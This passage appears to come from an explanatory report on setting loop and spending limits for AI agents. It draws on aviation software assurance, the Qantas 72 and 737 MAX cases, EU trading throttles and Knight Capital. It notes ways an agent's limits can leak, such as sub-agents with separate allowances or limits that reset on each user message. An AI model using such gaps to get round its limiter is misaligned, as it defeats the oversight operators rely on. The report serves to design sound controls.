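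On its product page *VCS*, EKE-Electronics claims SIL 2 for a driver vigilance device and lists EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, among the standards the device meets. The device shows a light after an interval called T1, then sounds a bell after T2, then applies the emergency brake after T3. The SIL 2 claim doesn't cover the choice of intervals, which the operator still has to justify.

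## How does aviation bound software that it cannot fully verify?

An airliner has to keep flying when its software fails, whereas a train can usually stop, so aviation regulators set very low limits on failure. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate that by testing, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Instead, regulators look closely at how companies develop software, and manufacturers build in limits that contain the harm if some of it is wrong.

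### Development assurance levels

A development assurance level (DAL) is a grade from A to E that depends on the worst effect a failure could have. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It lists the objectives a developer must meet at each level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
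| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a function should start only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. These three conditions have eight combinations. At level A, four tests are enough. All three conditions hold in one test, and in each of the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time.

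The levels don't correspond to measured failure rates. DO-178C is mainly a check that the code does what the requirements state, so a program can meet every objective and still carry out a mistaken requirement. Engineers use a separate safety assessment of the whole system to look for mistaken requirements.

### Fixed windows on a shared computer

Many aircraft run several programs on one computer, and a flight-control program at level A may share it with a maintenance program at level D. ARINC 653, an industry specification for aircraft operating systems, separates them by giving each a partition with its own memory and windows of processor time. *A Compositional Framework for Avionics (ARINC-653) Systems* describes a partition as one or more processes, the program's separate tasks.

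Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 ms:

| Time in the cycle | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | Flight control |
| 40–70 ms | Displays |
| 70–90 ms | Maintenance |
| 90–100 ms | Spare |

If the maintenance program enters an endless loop, the operating system still interrupts it at 90 ms, and the flight-control program starts its next window on time. The stuck program can waste only its own 20% of the processor's time.

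A task that hasn't finished when its window ends can continue in the next one, but a missed deadline is an error. If a process must finish within 200 ms and doesn't, the operating system reports this to its health monitor, the component that handles faults. The company that assembles the system chooses the response in advance and records it in a table. According to PTC's software manual *Partition HM table (ARINC for PikeOS code)*, this table lists the states a partition can be in, the errors that can occur in each state, and the action for each error.

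The table might specify a restart if the maintenance partition misses a deadline in normal operation, but a shutdown if it misses one during startup. Without the second rule, a program that failed during every startup could restart forever. An inspector can trigger each error and check the response against the table.

Time windows don't isolate programs completely. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, warns that one partition can slow another by interfering with its access to shared memory. The operating system therefore has to restrict shared resources as well as processor time. Two agents with separate call limits can likewise slow each other down through a shared database.

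*Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) points out that the specification lets the operating system's developers decide how to enforce partitioning, and often requires weaker guarantees than current hardware can provide. The paper proposes fixing the whole memory layout in advance, which reduces the work during flight and makes the system easier to verify. ARINC also notes that publishing a standard such as ARINC 653 doesn't oblige any airline to buy equipment that follows it.

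### Rate monitors and persistence times

A program can finish on time and still produce a dangerous command if its sensor data are wrong. A rate monitor checks for readings that change faster than is plausible. If *x*ₖ is the current reading, *x*ₖ₋₁ the previous one, Δ*t* the time between them and *r* the fastest plausible change, the monitor reports a fault when

|*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁| / Δ*t* > *r*

A rate limiter uses the same bound differently. It accepts the reading but lets the value it passes on change no faster than *r*.

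Brief electrical disturbances can make a healthy sensor give a few bad readings. To avoid rejecting the sensor too soon, engineers add a persistence time, which is how long a fault must last before the system acts on it. If the computer checks every 40 ms and the persistence time is one second, the fault must appear in about 25 checks in a row.

Like a watchdog timeout, the persistence time must be longer than harmless disturbances but shorter than the time in which bad data could cause harm. Even a well-chosen value can miss an intermittent fault if one good reading resets the timer. A sensor that is repeatedly wrong for 0.9 seconds and then right for 0.1 seconds would never trip a one-second monitor, although it is wrong 90% of the time.

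### The spikes on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew, twelve people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the cause to an error in how the flight computers filtered sensor data.

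The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers push the nose down. The A330 had three units supplying this angle, and its computers handled the readings as follows:

1. They compared all three readings every 40 ms. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
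2. To control the aircraft, they used the average of units 1 and 2, with a rate limiter to smooth out sudden changes.
3. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they immediately switched to the last good average and kept using it for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average without comparing the readings or limiting the rate of change. They then returned to step 2.

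This dealt correctly with a single spike, a steady drift or a unit that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there. On flight 72, unit 1 produced many short spikes, and two of them were 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB's simulations with Airbus give roughly this sequence for the first dive:

| Time from the first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Reading from unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
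| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Before 1 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| 1.6 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present at the one moment when they accepted a new value unchecked. The rate limiter then prolonged the error by slowing the return to the true angle. A false value that lasted about 0.4 seconds kept the nose-down command active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's control inputs had no effect.

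Having several computers didn't solve the problem. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the channels' software, but from the same specification. Slight timing differences between the channels did trigger a fault, and control passed to another computer. That computer used the same algorithm, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later.

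Airbus introduced the error while fixing an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an aircraft temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the other side. Airbus then changed the algorithm, introducing the 1.2-second memory. In its safety assessment, Airbus found that two units failing together could cause a false dive, but it did not find that a single unit could cause one by producing spikes at the right interval.

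Airbus had developed the software to the highest level of DO-178A, an earlier version of the standard. The aircraft also met its numerical target. The ATSB classified the event as hazardous, and the acceptable probability for hazardous events was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One such event in more than 28 million flight hours is a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The ATSB still considered the flaw a significant safety issue, and recommended that designers test how different inputs affect each mode of a safety-critical function, especially when it changes modes.

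In the redesign, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for readings that are inconsistent or oscillate over time. If a unit fails the check, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any one unit can no longer affect the algorithm.

A loop detector for an agent has a similar gap if a single different call clears its count.

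### A command that could repeat

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a limit resets too easily. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, lists repeated commands from a function called MCAS among the problems Boeing had to fix.

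The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, this makes the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement takes just over nine seconds.

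In both accidents, one faulty sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack and activated MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of how far it had already moved. If a pilot trimmed back only one degree after each 2.5-degree command, four commands would leave the stabiliser six degrees further nose-down than at the start. Eventually the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

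The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 changed what the limit counts and what resets it:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | No limit while the sensor showed a high angle | One per high-angle event |
| Start of an event | Not a separate condition for each command | The angle rises from below the threshold to above it, with the flaps up and the autopilot off |
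| Movement allowed | Up to 2.5 degrees for each command | Up to 2.5 degrees in total for each event, and less at higher speeds |
| What resets the limit | The pilot releases the trim switch | The angle falls sufficiently below the threshold |
| Sensors | One | Two, which must agree to within 5.5 degrees |
| Limit on stabiliser position | None that preserved enough control | MCAS stops if the stabiliser passes a reference position |

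A pilot can still interrupt MCAS with the trim switch, but doing so no longer gives MCAS its full range of stabiliser movement again. For example, if the limit is 2.5 degrees per event and MCAS has moved the stabiliser by one degree when the pilot uses the switch, it can add at most 1.5 degrees after the pilot releases the switch. It can do this only if the angle of attack is still high and increasing. Using the switch again doesn't allow any more movement.

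The new limit applies separately to each event in a flight. If the angle of attack falls far enough and then rises again, MCAS can activate again. This is necessary because a pilot may legitimately make several steep turns. The threshold for resetting is lower than the one for activation, so a reading that hovers around one value doesn't start a new event each time it crosses that value.

Other changes prevent harm from repeated MCAS activations. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses its own nose-down movement, so successive activations don't add up. The limit on stabiliser position applies however many times MCAS activates, so the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column. The software also guards against undetected oscillation in a sensor.

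The FAA describes the 5.5-degree limit on sensor disagreement as large enough to allow for expected variations but small enough to keep false readings from activating MCAS. Some variation is normal because the sensors are on opposite sides of the fuselage, where airflow differs, and because of manufacturing tolerances.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new flight-control software mandatory. The review took more than 22 months and over 60,000 hours of FAA staff time, although it also covered training, wiring and other systems.

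It is easy to make the same kind of mistake with agents. If a limit restarts with each user message, as LangChain's per-run limit does, a user who writes "stop, that's wrong" can give the agent a new allowance, just as the pilots' corrections did for MCAS.

### Run-time assurance

Boeing's engineers could write down exactly what MCAS should do, but for some functions, such as a neural network that steers a drone around obstacles, nobody can write complete requirements or test enough situations. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes run-time assurance, a way to use such functions. The computer scientist Lui Sha had earlier proposed a similar design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one.

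The 2021 edition of F3269 divides the system into five parts:

- **The complex function** produces the normal commands, and nobody has verified it to the level its task would require.
- **The input manager** checks the sensor data and supplies it to the other parts.
- **The safety monitor** checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a set of safe conditions.
- **The switch** determines whose commands reach the controls.
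- **The recovery function** is a simple, verified fallback, such as climbing, hovering or landing.

In a related system on US Air Force F-16 fighters, the pilot is the "complex function". The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

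In this arrangement, engineers prove safety mostly by verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The monitor only needs to detect when the drone is getting too close to a boundary, a condition that engineers can write and test. It doesn't need to determine whether the neural network chose a good route.

The complex function's failure rate still matters. Suppose it needs a rescue *f* times per flight hour, and the rescue fails with probability *p*. If these failures are independent, dangerous failures occur at a rate of

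*f* × *p*

If the complex function needs a rescue every 100 hours and the target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, *p* can be at most 10⁻⁵. If it needs one every hour, *p* can be at most 10⁻⁷, which is much harder to demonstrate. The manufacturer therefore needs some evidence about the complex function, though far less than if it had to meet the target alone.

The approach depends on two conditions. First, the monitor must have data on everything relevant to the danger. To keep a drone inside a boundary, the monitor needs the drone's position and speed. It may also need the wind and the battery level, because a strong tailwind lengthens the stopping distance and a drone with an empty battery can't hover. If the monitor and the neural network use the same satellite receiver, one false position can cause errors in both.

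**The fallback must be safe from every state in which it may take over.** Let *F* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the drone safe, and let τ be the longest delay between one check and the completed switch. The complex function may continue only if

every state the drone could reach within τ is in *F*

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres a second towards a boundary. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the delay before braking, τ, is half a second. If its speed stays constant during the delay, it travels 10 metres before braking and another 50 metres while stopping, for a total of 60 metres.

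But the neural network might accelerate the drone during that half-second. If the drone can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres a second before it starts braking. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of just over 68 metres. A monitor that switched 60 metres from the boundary would let the drone overshoot it by about eight metres. If the measured position could be wrong by five metres, the monitor should switch at about 73 metres.

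The fallback must also be safe when the monitor is wrong. Qantas flight 72 was flying normally when its stall protection pushed the nose down, injuring people. Similarly, a drone that lands automatically after a false alarm could come down on a road. The spare computers on flight 72 also failed as a fallback because they used the same algorithm that had caused the problem.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the complex function. If the monitor returned control as soon as the drone was one metre inside the trip line, the network might steer straight back across it, and control could pass between the two indefinitely. A lower return threshold, as in the new MCAS, or a cap on the number of returns would prevent this.

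An agent's limiter has a similar role to the monitor and the switch, which suggests certifying the limiter instead of the language model. But a limiter can guarantee only properties that it can check. For example, it may be able to guarantee that an agent never drafts more than ten payments in a minute, but not detect whether the tenth payment is a mistake.

### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C doesn't suit trained models well. A neural network usually performs the same calculations on every input, so a few tests can exercise every statement in its code without revealing much about its behaviour. A developer also can't trace each of the network's millions of numerical weights to a requirement.

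The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the trained model on separate data. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It excludes models that continue learning in service.

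The permitted conditions for a system that detects runways, for example, might include a range of distances, weather and lighting. If the training data contain few examples of runways in snow, the developer has to collect more or exclude snow from the permitted conditions. A monitor could then detect snow and switch the system off, although recognising unfamiliar conditions can be difficult.

In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and opened it for comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications and guidance, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. The proposed rules are not binding until EASA or the European Commission adopts them.

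SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine-learning systems. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The first version focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and then stay fixed.

A language-model agent would fit poorly into that scope. Even if its developer froze the model, its behaviour would still depend on the documents it reads and the tools it calls, which are harder to define than the distance to a runway.

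## What limits does the law place on trading algorithms that repeat themselves?

A trading algorithm is a program that decides details of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. Some can send thousands of orders a second. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a control that disables their trading system after a set number of repetitions. This European Commission regulation, which the industry calls RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and has applied since January 2018.

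The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The official UK text, current to 4 June 2026, shows no changes to the articles on limits, testing and alerts, but it omits any amendments the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, makes through its own instruments. The FCA has proposed moving a companion standard, RTS 7, into its own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, still treated the limits in RTS 6 as mandatory in February 2026.

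### The throttle and the other limits

Article 15 of RTS 6 lists checks that a firm must run on orders before they reach an exchange. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits block unusually large orders. A maximum message limit restricts how many messages the firm sends to submit, change or cancel orders. The firm must also block an order if it knows the trader has no permission to trade that share or other instrument. This check is similar to a tool allowlist.

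Article 15(3) sets the loop limit, which it calls "repeated automated execution throttles". The firm must count how many times a trading strategy has been applied. When the count reaches a preset number, the system must shut itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The regulation doesn't specify that number or the message limit. Firms' normal activity differs too much for one figure to suit them all. A market maker, which constantly offers to buy and sell, may update its prices thousands of times while another firm's algorithm sells a pension fund's shares in a few dozen pieces. But Article 15 doesn't set a permitted range either, unlike the European rule for train drivers, which requires the time limit to be between 5 and 60 seconds. A supervisor who thinks a throttle is too high therefore has to base that argument on the firm's own business.

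Under RTS 6, every order sent to an exchange must count towards the limits immediately. If a check blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the firm may override the check only for that trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection. These orders must pass through checks that the broker controls, even if the client runs its own checks, and only the broker may change the settings of the broker's checks. An agent's limiter similarly needs to be outside the agent's control.

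### The evidence a firm must produce

RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These cover the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions built up, and the number of exchanges used. The firm must then assess itself once a year. Its risk management function writes a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. RTS 6 doesn't require an outside body to certify the limits.

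The annual assessment includes stress tests, which must not affect live trading. The firm tests its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months. It also tests them at twice its highest trading volume from that period. Article 10 doesn't state whether to count messages per second or per day, although six million messages in an hour would strain a system much more than six million in a day.

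These tests cover the controls as well as the trading system, because a counter that falls behind under heavy traffic can't enforce a limit. But a runaway algorithm could easily exceed twice the firm's normal peak, so passing the test doesn't show that the controls would keep up with a runaway algorithm.

During trading hours, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithms. Alerts about unexpected activity must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and identify which algorithm sent each one.

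### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, before these European rules existed, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept filling orders that it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's program SMARS split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting code earlier in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

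In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working count. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

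Knight's staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million completed trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

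### Which limits would have stopped it

On average, SMARS made nearly 1,500 trades a second and lost about $170,000 a second. The size of each trade was unremarkable, at around 100 shares, so several common limits would have had little effect:

| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Maximum size for each child order | None, because the individual trades were small |
| Price collar | None as Knight had set it up, because its 9.5% collar didn't cover these orders |
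| Alert within five seconds | An earlier warning, but after about 7,400 trades |
| Message limit | Depends on whether the limit was below the faulty server's rate |
| Throttle of 1,000 trades for each parent order | Stops SMARS after at most 212,000 trades |
| Throttle of 1,000 trades for the whole strategy | Stops SMARS within about a second |
| Total shares for each parent order | Stops each order once it is full |

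If losses rose in proportion to trades, a throttle of 1,000 on each parent order would have allowed a loss of up to $24 million, while the same limit on the whole strategy would have allowed about $115,000. Under a third reading of Article 15(3), a firm counts one application of the strategy for each parent order. The count would then have reached only 212, so a throttle set at 1,000 would never have tripped.

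A low throttle on everything SMARS did would also have been impractical, since the program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. The limit on total shares, by contrast, can be exact without stopping legitimate work, because a customer who orders 500 shares never needs 501. The SEC similarly noted that Knight had no control comparing orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Where an agent's task has a natural total, such as one reminder for each overdue invoice, its limiter can use that total in the same way.

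A limit on Knight's overall exposure would have worked too. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, they passed the limit within the first second. Staff had to spot the breach on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

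An allowlist of strategies might not have helped, because the flag was permitted and only the code it triggered was wrong. To catch the error, Knight would have had to check that all eight servers were running the approved version, as a limiter does when it pins a tool.

### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such failures. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to the market, which must have controls "reasonably designed" to do two things:

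- **Block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits**, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
- **Block erroneous orders**, including those that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates.

Like RTS 6, the rule lets the firm set its own numerical limits. It doesn't require a separate throttle that disables a system after a certain number of repetitions, so a broker can choose another way to prevent duplicate orders. This flexibility suits unusual businesses, but it gives an inspector less to test. An inspector can test a throttle by running a strategy past the limit and checking whether the system shuts off.

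Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. According to the SEC, Knight's staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

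Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

### How firms choose and defend their limits

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how national regulators should apply RTS 6. It isn't binding, but firms can use it to check their own compliance. It follows a 2024 review that ESMA and national regulators carried out after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. They found that most firms had built the required checks into their trading, but practices varied and weren't always robust.

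ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. The throttle must be a hard block. Traders must not be able to override a hard block themselves or get around it by splitting an order into smaller ones, and changing its threshold requires a review involving the risk and compliance functions. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can override it.

The briefing also covers the kind of fault that ruined Knight. Citing the risk of loops, ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders.

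Every firm in scope needs a throttle for each instrument it trades algorithmically, unless the strategy doesn't involve preset repetition or another control already achieves the same goal. A firm that leaves the throttle out must justify this in its annual self-assessment. The first exception could be risky if firms read it broadly. For example, Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, and repeated itself only because of a fault.

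A throttle's effect also depends on what counts as one strategy. ESMA warns that, without a shared definition, firms may group many activities into a single strategy or claim to have thousands. If each strategy has its own throttle, a firm with 2,000 strategies and a limit of 500 executions each could make a million executions before every throttle tripped. An agent that starts sub-agents with separate limits can multiply its allowance in the same way. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective. This makes artificial splitting harder to defend but leaves room for judgement.

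ESMA expects each firm to document how it sets its thresholds and to support its method with quantitative data. The firm should consider the type of trading, the instruments and exchanges, market conditions, its risk tolerance, and the signals that drive its algorithms. It should test the controls before using them, after major changes, and after any incident that suggests they aren't working. It should also record how often each control trips and use those figures when revising the thresholds.

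There is little public evidence about the thresholds firms choose. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on interviews in 2021 with 19 practitioners, including three regulators. The interviewees said little about throttles and other checks on orders. The study suggests, as speculation, that firms may set the limits so generously that nobody runs into them, or may "set and forget" them. The interviewees came from the researcher's professional network, so they may not be typical.

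The FCA later examined ten UK trading firms, large and small, for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate checks on orders, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and instrument. But some hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for the checks, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. The review doesn't publish any thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the limits are too generous. The FCA also required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, called attestations, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom-of-information request.

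### When the trader is an AI agent

RTS 6 can apply to AI agents, although it doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Under ESMA's reading, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order beyond where to send it, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. An investment firm whose language-model agent chose the size or timing of trades would therefore need the same limits, including a throttle unless the firm could justify omitting one. If the agent only suggested trades and a person chose and placed the orders without an algorithm, RTS 6 would not require these limits.

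ESMA tells firms to consider signals from less predictable technology, including generative AI, when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so a trading agent's loop limit comes from financial law.

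## How should a threshold be set when normal workloads vary?

An agent's limit must be high enough for nearly all legitimate runs to finish and low enough to stop a runaway run before the loss becomes intolerable. A watchdog timeout has the same two bounds, and the process safety time determines the upper one. An engineer can often calculate the longest legitimate pass through a controller's program, but an operator can only estimate an agent's longest legitimate run from earlier runs.

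### The loss bound

At the accounting agent's average of $3.33 a call, a tolerable loss of $500 allows 150 calls. But a runaway agent may keep making its most expensive call, and if that call costs $10, 150 of them cost $1,500.

Let *L* be the tolerable loss, *c* the highest price of one call, and *k* the number of further calls that may get through before the limiter's stop takes effect. The cap *N* must then satisfy

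(*N* + *k*) × *c* ≤ *L*

With a tolerable loss of $500, a $10 call and five late calls, the cap is 45.

Whether a loss is tolerable also depends on how often it happens. If a company starts 10,000 runs a day and one of them gets stuck and wastes $500, the company loses $182,500 a year. Several runs can also go wrong together, because a corrupted record or a broken tool affects every run that uses it. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. It estimates that uncontrolled failures among ten or more parallel agents could cost over $100 an hour. An operator with many agents therefore needs a shared budget as well as a cap on each run.

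Sometimes a runaway run costs so much more than a normal one that the exact threshold hardly matters. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a research workflow that ran up a $47,000 bill, although a run with proper limits should have cost less than $50. One agent analysed the material and passed it to a second agent for checking, and the second agent always passed it back. A spending cap of either $100 or $500 would have stopped the loop without affecting normal runs.

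### The coverage bound

For the lower bound, the operator can collect records of successful runs and set the limit at the length of the longest one. A larger sample makes this limit more likely to be high enough for future work.

Let *x* be the length that 99% of legitimate runs do not exceed. The chance that any one run is shorter than *x* is at most 0.99. If the operator collects *n* independent runs, the chance that all of them are shorter than *x* is at most 0.99ⁿ. Only in that case can the longest run in the sample fall short of *x*, so the operator can be confident that the limit covers 99% of future runs with a probability of at least

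1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the operator needs 299 runs. Statisticians call the result a tolerance limit. It doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, which is useful for agents because a few of their runs may be far longer than the rest.

Higher coverage takes many more runs:

| Share of future runs within the limit | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
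|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many operators each collected 299 runs, at least 19 in 20 would get a limit that covers 99% of their future work. The others would get a limit that covers less than that and wouldn't know it.

If the limit is set at the longest observed run, a single unusually long run can make it far too high. If 298 runs took fewer than 140 calls and one took 900, the limit is 900. An operator who wants some protection against this can collect 473 runs and use the second longest, which gives the same coverage and confidence. The operator must choose this rule before looking at the data, because dropping a run afterwards invalidates the calculation.

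The runs also have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks provide much less information than runs on 300 separate tasks. When Chen and colleagues calculate their token budgets, they count each task as one observation, however many subtasks it contains, and they learn only from subtasks whose completion they have verified. They score each task by how far its demand exceeded a baseline fitted on other tasks, sort the scores, and use the one in position

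⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of tasks they are prepared to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 tasks and an α of 5%, they use the 96th score. With 50 tasks and an α of 1%, they would need the 51st, which doesn't exist, so the method produces no budget. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment is empirical and doesn't guarantee a particular coverage.

The full system, which also includes other controls, didn't reduce overall success on ordinary tasks. The success rate stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with another. But success on retail tasks fell from 69% to 64% with the first model, so an overall average can hide worse results for some users.

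An existing limit distorts the data used to set a new one. If the limiter already stops runs at 150 calls, the records contain no successful run longer than that. An operator who then set the new limit at the 99th percentile of completed runs would lower the limit and cut off more runs. Repeating this each quarter would keep lowering it. The operator can avoid this by collecting data under a much looser cap and recording each stopped run as "longer than the cap" instead of discarding it.

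The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. That assumption would fail if, for example, a new model version made twice as many calls for the same work. If one in ten of the old runs used more than half the limit, the new version would exceed the limit in one run in ten instead of one in a hundred, and this could not be predicted from the 299 old runs alone.

### How much agent runs vary

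The best data on the length of agent runs come from coding. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the solution. Each model attempted each problem four times.

On average, the problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the problem that used the fewest. Token use also varied across the four attempts at the same problem. The highest count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Problems with high token use also varied the most between attempts, so the runs closest to a limit are the hardest to predict.

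*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar spread. It compared cleaner and messier versions of the same software on 27 tasks, with ten trials on each version. Depending on the task, agents working on the cleaner version used from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more, with a median of 4.5% fewer. An operator who measured only one or two tasks could have concluded either that cleaner code reduces token use or that it increases it.

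Small changes elsewhere can move the whole distribution:

| What changed | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Two models used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 | Bai and colleagues |
| The task description | Replacing a full specification with plain prose raised token use by 29.7% and turns by 16.4% | *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) |
| The harness | The cost per finished feature varied about 2.5-fold with the same model | Earlier work that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises |

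An operator therefore can't safely copy another company's threshold. For example, SPOQ recommends a budget of 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for a standard task. The two costlier models in the table averaged at least 25 times that total on Bai and colleagues' problems, though those problems may be much larger than SPOQ's tasks.

Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing information. If the tolerable loss is defined in dollars, the limit should be set in dollars.

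### Do longer runs succeed more often?

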